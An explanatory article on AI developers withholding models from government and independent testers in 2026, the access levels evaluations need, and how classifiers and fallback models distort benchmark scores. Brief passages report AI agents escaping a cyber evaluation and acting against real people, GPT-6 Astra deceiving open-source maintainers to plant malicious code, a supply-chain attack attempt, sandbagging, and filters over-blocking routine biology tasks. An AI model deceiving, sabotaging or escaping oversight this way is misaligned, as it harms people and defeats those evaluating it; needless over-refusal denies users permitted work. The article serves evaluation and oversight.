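# When AI developers decline to have their models tested, and how evaluations record it

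## What it means for a developer to refuse testing

Most outside testing of AI models for dangerous abilities and faults depends on the developer's permission, which developers often give but sometimes refuse. On 22 September 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that typically tests such models before public release, reportedly did not get these. The White House had asked both companies not to share the models until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. On 12 October the UK's AI minister said that AISI would keep its early access to new models, as Stan reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

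A developer refuses testing when it denies or limits testing of its model, or attaches conditions that the tester cannot accept. The clearest case is withholding the model entirely, but many refusals are partial.

### Evaluations, evaluators and deployed systems

An evaluation is a structured test of an AI system. Researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some evaluations measure what a system can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Others look for bad behaviour such as lying, and some examine the company's safety procedures rather than the model.

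An external evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that evaluates its models. External evaluators include government institutes such as AISI, academics, and nonprofits such as METR and SecureBio. Developers also run their own evaluations, but they have an interest in the results. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, described the standard practice as "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

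Pre-release testing takes place before the public or customers can use the model, while the developer can still delay the release or add protections. After release, people use a deployed system, which includes the model, its filters, its instructions and the surrounding software. This system can differ a good deal from the model alone. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners and gave Fable 5, the version for general release, extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that screen requests, which Mythos 5 lacks according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. A hacking test could therefore give very different scores for the two, even though the underlying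 model is the same.

### Why consent matters

Whether a tester needs permission depends first on who holds the weights. A closed model runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Outsiders send it prompts under the developer's terms, and the developer can close their accounts or change the filters at any time. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model without the company's permission. AISI tested the hacking abilities of two such open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The developer of an open-weight model still decides who sees it before release, and can keep the training data private afterwards.

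Paying customers can also test a closed model, but only through the deployed system. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this system's guardrails can hide the model's capabilities, and that rate limits can leave a tester with too few answers for a statistically sound result.

A test that AISI published in December 2026 gives an idea of what testers can do with more access. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with hardened defences and no planted way in, and asked OpenAI models to take administrative control of its research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models ran with their safeguards disabled.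 With the safeguards on, a failed run could have meant either that the model lacked the skill or that a filter had blocked it. But because the safeguards were off, the result doesn't describe the systems that customers use.

The need for consent also gives developers leverage over the people who test their models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies.

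### Levels of access

A developer can permit testing to varying degrees. Charnock and colleagues separate three things it can grant or withhold: access to the model, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes along with the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). With grey-box access, the evaluator may also see log-probabilities (how likely the model was to produce each word or word fragment) or fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen data). White-box access adds the activations (the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer) and the gradients (the signals used in training to adjust the model's weights). Charnock and colleagues combine these types of access with information and time into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level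 below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What an evaluator can find out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training and the option to switch filters off | System prompt, outline of training topics, details of safeguards, the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Obvious weaknesses and a rough idea of the worst the model can do |
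| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, control over sampling, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds tool settings and detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | Abilities that ordinary prompting does not bring out, firmer estimates, and specific gaps in the safeguards |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective and direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Hidden behaviour that prompting misses entirely, and whether the developer's reported results hold up |

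One gain from AL1 to AL2 is that rare replies become easier to measure. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only send prompts needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that reply even once. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that exact reply directly. A model that declines a request may also still have the relevant knowledge, and fine-tuning can bring it out.

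The argument for AL3 is that some behaviour leaves little trace in a model's text. For example, a model may deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Measuring the model's activations may help detect this, but the evidence comes from open-weight models. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box methods on a closed model.

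Charnock and colleagues interpret the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as requiring at least AL1, though the code calls for "appropriate" access and leaves much of the detail open. In practice, evaluators have often had much less time than AL1 specifies. The external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had a week or less. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR in September 2026 that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

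Some newer arrangements offer deeper access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements OpenAI has signed with four external evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI says the evaluators receive model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, and training and evaluation data, as each evaluation requires. The kinds of information offered come close to AL3, but it is less clear how much of it the evaluators will see in practice. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant.

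### Six kinds of developer refusal

Developers can refuse at any point from the first request for access to the publication of the results.

1. The developer withholds the model. Anthropic did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September 2026, and had not confirmed why when ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* appeared.
2. The developer grants too little access or time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, which tests models' biology capabilities, five business days with its Astra model before release, and SecureBio got four, as NPR reported.
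3. The terms of use forbid the test. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* mentions that its commercial terms restrict the development of competing AI models, which could rule out some testing by a rival developer.
4. The developer sets data conditions that the tester cannot accept. ARC Prize, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, requires that providers keep none of its private test data, while Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for its most capable models.
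5. The developer withholds consent to publish. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require testers to get the company's written approval before they publish, so a "no" at that stage can keep a finished test from the public.
6. The developer does not answer. An evaluator might ask for early access and still have no reply on the day of release.

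These categories are not sharply defined. Whether offering a tester five days amounts to a refusal depends on how much time the test needs. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for external evaluations, puts that time at 20 business days or more in many cases, and SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had. When a developer sets conditions on data, the tester may be the one who declines. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because it could not accept a condition set by Anthropic.

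Silence is harder to classify, because a developer that doesn't answer a request may have decided not to take part or may have missed the message. Non-participation is the broader term for a developer's absence from an evaluation or survey it was invited to join, whether it declined or did not answer. Some agreements also allow a silent exit, which lets a developer leave an evaluation without the public learning that it took part.

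### One prompt, three ways to fail

In AI testing, "refusal" can also mean a model's reply that declines a request. Suppose a tester wants to ask Claude Fable 5 to write a working exploit for a known flaw in an old web server.

A developer refusal occurs when a developer, such as Anthropic, denies the tester an account or prohibits the test in its terms. The tester never sends the prompt, and so learns nothing about how the model would have responded. In a model refusal, the model receives the prompt and replies that it will not help. This is a test result, and in a test of safeguards it may be the one the developer hoped for.

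A classifier may also block the prompt before the model answers. This provider block gives some information about the deployed system but doesn't measure the model's own ability. A different, usually weaker model may then answer the blocked prompt as a fallback. In that case, the tester gets an answer, possibly even a working exploit, that Fable 5 did not write.

Model refusals and provider blocks are easy to mix up in the data. Anthropic's interface for programmers returns the same code, "refusal", for both, as Bricken, Murag and Grace explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (2026). A count of "refusal" codes therefore combines the two. A separate field can name the category of the block, such as "cyber", but according to Anthropic's documentation it is sometimes empty. A fallback can be even harder to notice. Once a conversation has moved to the substitute model,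 later prompts may go straight there with no marker in the answer itself, so the tester has to check the technical record attached to each response.

### The reasons developers give

The stated reasons for limiting tests concern trade secrets, security, cost, government instructions and doubts about the test itself. Developers gave some of these reasons, and researchers who have studied why developers limit tests gave others.

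Testing could expose a developer's trade secrets. OpenAI has its testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and says it reviews their publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. An evaluator with access to a model's log-probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

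The security argument against deep access is that it could cause harm if it leaked or a tester abused it. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often want a "helpful-only" model, a version that answers any request, even a harmful one. They may also learn exactly which prompts get past the filters, which an attacker would want to know. Anthropic also gives safety as the reason for its 30-day retention rule, and it does not offer zero data retention for the models concerned anywhere customers can use them.

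External testing also burdens the developer, whose staff have to set up secure access and oversee the work. A long evaluation can delay a release, and the model may change in the meantime, so that customers get a different version from the one tested. Sometimes the expense falls on the tester. When OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous malicious users could make its open-weight model gpt-oss, it asked outsiders to review its experiments rather than repeat them, because few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure to run them.

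In the September 2026 case, the reported reason for refusing was a government instruction. According to ITPro, a senior US official told Politico that the request was justified because "they're American companies", and said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

Developers may also think that a test measures the wrong thing. OpenAI objected to how ARC Prize ran GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a logic-puzzle test. The official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after each action, and the model scored 7.8%. OpenAI reran the test with two of its own settings, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, and reported 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI was disputing the method, not refusing the test, but a company that expects such a gap has a reason to decline later testing. François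 Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings of this kind as fair, provided that all customers can use them and that testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

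## Keeping a model from government testers before release

Government institutes, like other testers, need a developer's consent to test its models. AISI began testing models before release in early 2024, always under voluntary arrangements. In September 2026, it lacked access to at least one of the most capable new models.

### From agreement to published findings

Before testing, developers sign an agreement with the government testing body. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signs agreements that cover evaluations before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. AISI has "long-standing arrangements" with the major developers, according to its director, Henry de Zoete. A developer can decline to sign, or sign and later withhold a particular model, because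 AISI has no statutory right to the model.

The developer then decides which version to hand over. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. The version may also differ from the one customers get. AISI examined a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, OpenAI said in December 2026 that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. If a developer supplies only a heavily guarded version, the institute can run a test, but it may not be the test it wanted.

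The institute also needs a secure place to run the model, where outsiders cannot steal it and it cannot act outside the test. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments. In 2026, AISI failed to keep AI agents within a routine cyber evaluation, and they took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and in October described the security changes it had made. A developer worried about either risk can withhold its model until it is satisfied with the institute's security.

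Some tests now take a long time. GPT-6 Astra's median run through Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, lasted 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security. AISI has found that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes how capable the agent appears, so a rushed test may understate what a model can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, so an institute has to start preparing such a test before the model arrives. The developer sets the release date, and the pre-release period ends then whether or not the testers have finished.

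Government testers first share their findings privately. In the US, evaluators from several agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, and any changes the developer makes in response are voluntary. In Britain, the prime minister received the Zero Energy findings before AISI published them. A developer that receives bad results at this stage can still release the model as planned.

A public summary is the last step, and it isn't always published. AISI and its US counterpart published joint accounts of their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 that December. Developers' own announcements can give less detail about who did the testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions external testing of the model's safeguards but doesn't name AISI.

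### Britain's voluntary arrangement

The British arrangement goes back to November 2023, when Rishi Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park as prime minister. Developers and governments agreed there to work together on testing, though the companies' promises had no legal force. Britain also launched the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, to test new types of AI before and after release, according to a speaker in the Lords debate transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026).

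Some companies were slow to keep their commitments. AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun pre-release testing, but that May, *Governance of AI* (2024), a report by the House of Commons science committee, raised concern that AISI had reportedly been unable to get some developers' models. The MPs wanted the government to name any developer that had refused and explain why. AISI published its first post devoted to a pre-release test of a named model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, six months after the committee's report.

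By 2026 AISI was getting early access to some of the most capable models. It tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April, and in June a minister told the Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations given access to Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In June the US government also began to restrict who could use American models. It barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models after officials learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Anthropic took the models off the world market for several weeks, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of Financial Times reporting. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. This was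 the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Officials continued to call companies' participation voluntary, even as companies came to need government approval for their lists of partners who could use the most sensitive models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

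### The models that AISI missed in September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to vetted US organisations. ITPro reported that this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluations of an Anthropic model. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested in advance.

De Zoete addressed the gap in a letter to Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", so by his account Anthropic had not singled AISI out. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, de Zoete also pointed to the Astra test and wrote that AISI's relationships with developers let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". That is a weaker claim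 than having access to every important release.

Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained on 7 September that AISI had left the committee's request to meet unconfirmed for almost two months and then proposed a date when MPs would be away.

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out later in September, when Politico also reported a White House request that US authorities test new models first. There is better evidence for the request than for what the companies did about it. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, but that OpenAI declined to comment and Anthropic did not immediately respond. AISI therefore probably had no access to these three models before their release. De Zoete's letter confirms that it had no such access to Mythos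 5.1.

### Competing explanations

Anthropic seems more likely to have been waiting for clearance than to have fallen out with AISI. It had given AISI earlier Mythos models, and when it launched Mythos 5.1 it said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible. Still, Anthropic may have chosen to leave AISI out, since it controlled the model and the reported White House intervention was a request, not an order.

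Pressure from Washington fits the facts better. When AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, some British officials immediately suspected a US request, though nobody had confirmed one yet. Politico later traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is responsible for cybersecurity policy at the White House. The idea behind the request was several months old. In May, some US officials already wanted the government to get new models first, without a power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

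The White House's request put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic but still left them a choice. They had to either withhold models from AISI or displease the White House, according to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, enikos.gr's Greek account of Politico's story. Anthropic appeared to have complied, but it declined to comment.

This explanation does not easily account for GPT-6 Astra. The US official who defended the request described it as the policy for every new frontier model, yet AISI tested Astra before its release, in the same week that it did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release. Nothing made public so far explains the difference. US authorities may have finished with Astra in time for OpenAI to share it with AISI, or they may have applied the policy less consistently than the official suggested.

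British officials told the Financial Times that the loss of Mythos 5.1 pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies. This is mainly a claim about motive, so it could be true whether Anthropic or the White House made the decision. The June restrictions on foreign users support it, as does the contrast with April 2024, when the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them.

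US officials instead cited security, saying they wanted to review the models and protect US systems before partners received them. A rule that US authorities test first would serve either motive, and a refusal under such a rule is weak evidence about the model itself. The White House also reversed its position within weeks, which would be unlikely if it had a settled policy of keeping models from allies.

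### The US agreements and the secret framework

OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US government in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

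The online education company DeepLearning.AI noted in *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* that the companies had entered the agreements by choice and that the government had not disclosed the terms. An American developer was formally as free to turn down CAISI as AISI, but the US government had much more leverage, as Anthropic had found in June when it lost its foreign customers for several weeks.

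An executive order in June asked developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government review 30 days before release, the broadcaster KEYT reported. If US reviewers take most of the 30 days and foreign partners have to wait for them to finish, AISI may get only a few days with a model, even when the developer is willing to share it.

The order didn't include a procedure for the reviews. White House officials wrote one over the summer and planned to share it only with the participating companies, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. They also told companies that the government would review only closed models, as GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* reported.

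The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and went to court to enforce the request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September it narrowed the request to four categories of records, including the framework's text, its legal basis and the documents identifying the government's "trusted partners".

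On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The office withheld it under three exemptions, which protect classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged communications within government. The office refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

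Without these records, outsiders can't tell whether the request to keep models from AISI followed a written rule, or whether the framework treats AISI as a trusted partner.

US test results have also become harder to see. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal. By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader, and it still wasn't publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). When a developer gave a model to US testers but withheld it from AISI, the public was unlikely to see any government's results.

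### What AISI could do after release

After a model's release, AISI's options depended on who could use it. Once Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were on general sale, anyone with an account could use them. AISI could therefore test them as a customer, with the filters in place, and later ask the developers for a version with fewer safeguards.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, so AISI couldn't run even a basic test of it without Anthropic's permission. AISI could still study the previous model, Mythos 5, and on 23 October it published an analysis of why that model had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people's programs rely on) during AISI's testing. But a new version can behave differently from the old one, so those findings are only a rough guide to Mythos 5.1.

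AISI could no longer influence the launch, and the British government lost the time to prepare that early access gives it. In April 2026, about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, ministers used AISI's findings in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) to warn companies about AI-assisted hacking. For Mythos 5.1, they had no such findings of their own and would have had to rely on Anthropic or the US government.

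AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra suggests what a missed test might have found. Researchers gave Astra difficult hacking challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve, in a setting that seemed to have accidental internet access. Other AI models simulated the result of each action, so Astra couldn't reach any real network. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra targeted simulated open-source projects unrelated to its assignment. It wrote malicious code, invented identities to deceive developers, and made legitimate contributions to win their trust before trying to get the malicious code accepted. AISI found that Astra behaved this way more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI had no chance to look for the same behaviour in Mythos 5.1 before launch.

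### October to December 2026

The White House had dropped its request by 11 October, the Telegraph reported. Neither the companies nor President Trump's representatives immediately commented when Reuters asked, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The Telegraph attributed the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. After the reversal, developers could share their models with AISI but didn't have to.

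OpenAI seems to have given AISI access to GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing it in mid-November. AISI published the results of its Zero Energy test of the model on 1 December, and OpenAI said that AISI had used a pre-release version. OpenAI added that the public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests. AISI described its results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

There is less evidence about Anthropic. AISI said in December that it planned further Zero Energy tests with other companies' models, but a plan to test a model doesn't show that its developer has agreed to early access.

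AISI's own publications barely show the September gap. As of 25 November, no title in AISI's list of blog posts named Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, and none announced that AISI had lacked access to a model. The list alone did not show whether AISI never received these models, tested them privately or had yet to write up the results. De Zoete's letter shows which was true of Mythos 5.1 before its launch. For the other three, the public has only press reports of a request that the companies have not discussed.

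## When safeguards and data rules block a test

An evaluator who cannot get a model before release can often buy access afterwards, as AISI could have done with Claude Opus 5.5, but paid access doesn't guarantee a complete test. After Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, several independent organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate it. Filters outside the model blocked some of their prompts, and a new data storage rule led some evaluators to withhold others.

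### The path of a flagged prompt

Suppose a benchmark includes a question about how a mutation changes the shell of a virus. The evaluator's software sends the question to Fable 5, but Anthropic's classifiers screen it first. At launch, they checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation (using one model's answers to train another). If the classifiers flag the question, Fable 5 never receives it.

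The effect of a flag depended on how the evaluator used the model. In Anthropic's own apps, including its coding tool Claude Code, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 automatically answered flagged questions. Most evaluators used the API, the interface through which other programs send prompts to the model, and there a flagged question got a refusal. The evaluator could count the question as failed or turn on an option that sent it to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

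Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a fallback occurred. That works for a person reading the screen, but evaluators typically use software to collect and grade answers. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer text, so anyone who graded the answers without searching the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. In a long task, the switch could also happen partway through, and the result would then be the work of both models.

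Outright blocks can go unnoticed too. In a small July test, *PeerRank · Run "Mondial"* (2026), four of Fable 5's 80 answers came back blank, and the API logged them as successful. The judges scored each blank at roughly 1 out of 10, and Fable 5 came last in factual knowledge. Without the blanks, its overall average would have been about 8.8, which would have put it first.

Anthropic had planned a safeguard that would have been even harder to detect. Fable 5 would still have answered requests about developing the most advanced language models, but Anthropic would have made it less effective by changing the prompt, the model's internal activity or a small part of its weights, without telling the user. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and dropped the plan within 48 hours. The change log of the system card, Anthropic's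 technical report on the model, describes the replacement as a fallback to an Opus model. Under the original plan, an evaluator who saw a low score on an AI research task could easily have concluded that Fable 5 lacked the skill.

### How evaluators scored the blocked tasks

Evaluators had to decide whether to measure Fable 5 itself or the service that customers received. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measured the service. It tested Fable 5 before launch with Opus 4.8 as the fallback and included Opus 4.8's answers in the score (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

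Vals AI, which focuses on economically useful work such as law, finance and coding, published two sets of scores. It ran the tests with the fallback on because the API refused so many requests, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). It also calculated the scores with every refusal counted as a failure.

The third group ran Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI agents on long professional tasks with checkable results. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reports more than 1,000 tasks across 55 fields of work, developed with over 250 industry experts. The evaluators used Claude Code and searched its logs to separate the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone from those that also involved Opus 4.8.

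| Evaluator | How often the safeguards intervened | Score with fallback answers | Score without them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | About 8% of tasks | 64.9 | Not given |
| Vals AI, overall index | Not given | 75.15% | 74.92%, with blocks as failures |
| Vals AI, GPQA Diamond | Nearly all biology questions | 93.18% | 55.56%, with blocks as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% of tasks | 22.0% | 22.8%, on untouched tasks only |

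*Claude's Benchmark Problems* is the source for the lower Vals AI scores and all the Agents' Last Exam results. It gives Vals AI's overall score with fallback as 75.14%, which is 0.01 percentage points lower than on Vals AI's own page.

Fable 5 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index, and the fallback answers probably don't explain its lead on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Its blended score on the exam was 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8 in second place. Opus 4.8 supplied the fallback answers, which covered 9% of the questions. If it did about as well on those as on the rest of the exam, they added roughly 4 points to the blended score, and Fable 5 would have stayed ahead without them.

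The Agents' Last Exam results are less flattering. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, it scored 22.8%, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The filters don't seem to have made this set easier by removing the hardest tasks, since GPT-5.5 scored almost the same, 24.0%, in the comparison that covered all tasks.

The published figures are slightly inconsistent, though. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 stepped in. If those made up 35% of tasks and the pass rate on the rest was 22.8%, the combined score should be about 21.0%, one percentage point below the reported 22.0%. The evaluators may have weighted the tasks unequally, or the 35% may include some tasks that they counted elsewhere as unaffected.

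### Why the overall index barely moved

Counting blocks as failures lowered Fable 5's score by only 0.23 points on Vals AI's overall index, but by 37.62 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Its rank on GPQA Diamond fell from second to 94th.

The index fell by only 0.23 points because GPQA Diamond had little or no weight in it. When one test's score drops, a composite index falls by that drop multiplied by the test's weight. If GPQA Diamond had been one of ten equally weighted tests, its drop alone would have lowered the index by about 3.8 points. Its actual weight was therefore at most about 0.6%, and the index mostly reflected tasks that the classifiers did not affect.

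The two GPQA scores also indicate roughly how many questions the filters blocked. The 37.62 points between them come from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after a block. Fable 5 answered 55.56% of the questions correctly by itself, so if both scores come from the same runs, the filters blocked between about 38% and 44% of the set. The lower score therefore reflects the filters much more than Fable 5's knowledge of science.

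The overall rate of fallback can mislead, just as an overall score can. Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis found fallback on only 2% of the tasks in GDPval-AA, its test of real-world office work, whereas the rate on the programming test ProgramBench was 100%. These figures can all be correct, because sessions and tasks are different units and a science exam contains more questions about viruses than the average customer asks. But a biologist who read "fewer than 5%" would get a poor idea of how often to expect fallback.

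### Same model, different filter

Test scores can change when Anthropic changes the classifiers but not the model. When Fable 5 returned to the market after its suspension in June, it came with a new cybersecurity classifier. The AI data company Mercor repeated its software engineering test, APEX-SWE, and Fable 5 scored 54.8%, roughly 10 points less than at its debut. Mercor attributed the fall mainly to the new classifier, which flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often and sent them to Opus 4.8. Scores on professional services tasks hardly changed. Someone comparing only the two APEX-SWE scores might have thought the model had become worse at programming.

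The problem continued with the next version. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that in September a fallback model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks in SRE Bench, a test of keeping online services running. The score was 22.90% (60 tasks) with that help and 10.69% (28 tasks) with the assisted tasks counted as failures. Fable 5.1 succeeded on about 42% of the 67 tasks it attempted without help.

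All three percentages describe the same runs. A company deciding whether to buy Fable 5.1 for this work would want the 22.90% figure if it planned to use the fallback. The 42% figure comes closest to the model's own ability, but it covers only tasks that did not trigger the filters, which may have been easier than the rest.

Safeguards can also block a model partway through a task. On most of the biology benchmarks that the company LatchBio ran on Fable 5.1, the majority of refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median such case, the model had run four commands and produced about 1,900 tokens (words or word fragments) of output. A score of zero for such a task does not show whether the work was going well before the block. LatchBio recommended enabling a fallback model so that users would not lose their progress.

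### Counting provider blocks separately

A benchmark can avoid some of this confusion by recording who refused. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) does this for biology. It has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 "red-team" tasks that conceal a hazard. In one red-team task, the user asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence file reveals that it is a toxin. The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, giving each combination three attempts at every task.

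A program first checked the record of each attempt for signs of a provider block, such as a stock phrase from OpenAI's filter or the code "refusal" from Anthropic. Another AI model then read the remaining records to identify attempts where the tested model itself had declined. Wintermute and colleagues calculated the rates of provider blocks and model refusals as shares of all attempts, so the two can be added together.

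For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%. Only about 60% of the tasks reached the model, so it declined roughly 7% of those it received. In a second experiment, the researchers asked models to judge whether each task was safe to accept. The filter again blocked 40% of routine tasks, and GPT-5.5 rejected 20% of the total, or a third of those it received.

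Artificial Analysis released its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index gives credit for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the test simulates what a motivated user could get from each model. Closed models run on their developers' own services, while open-weight models run locally without safety classifiers. The launch article discusses API refusals and model refusals separately, but the main score covers the whole service.

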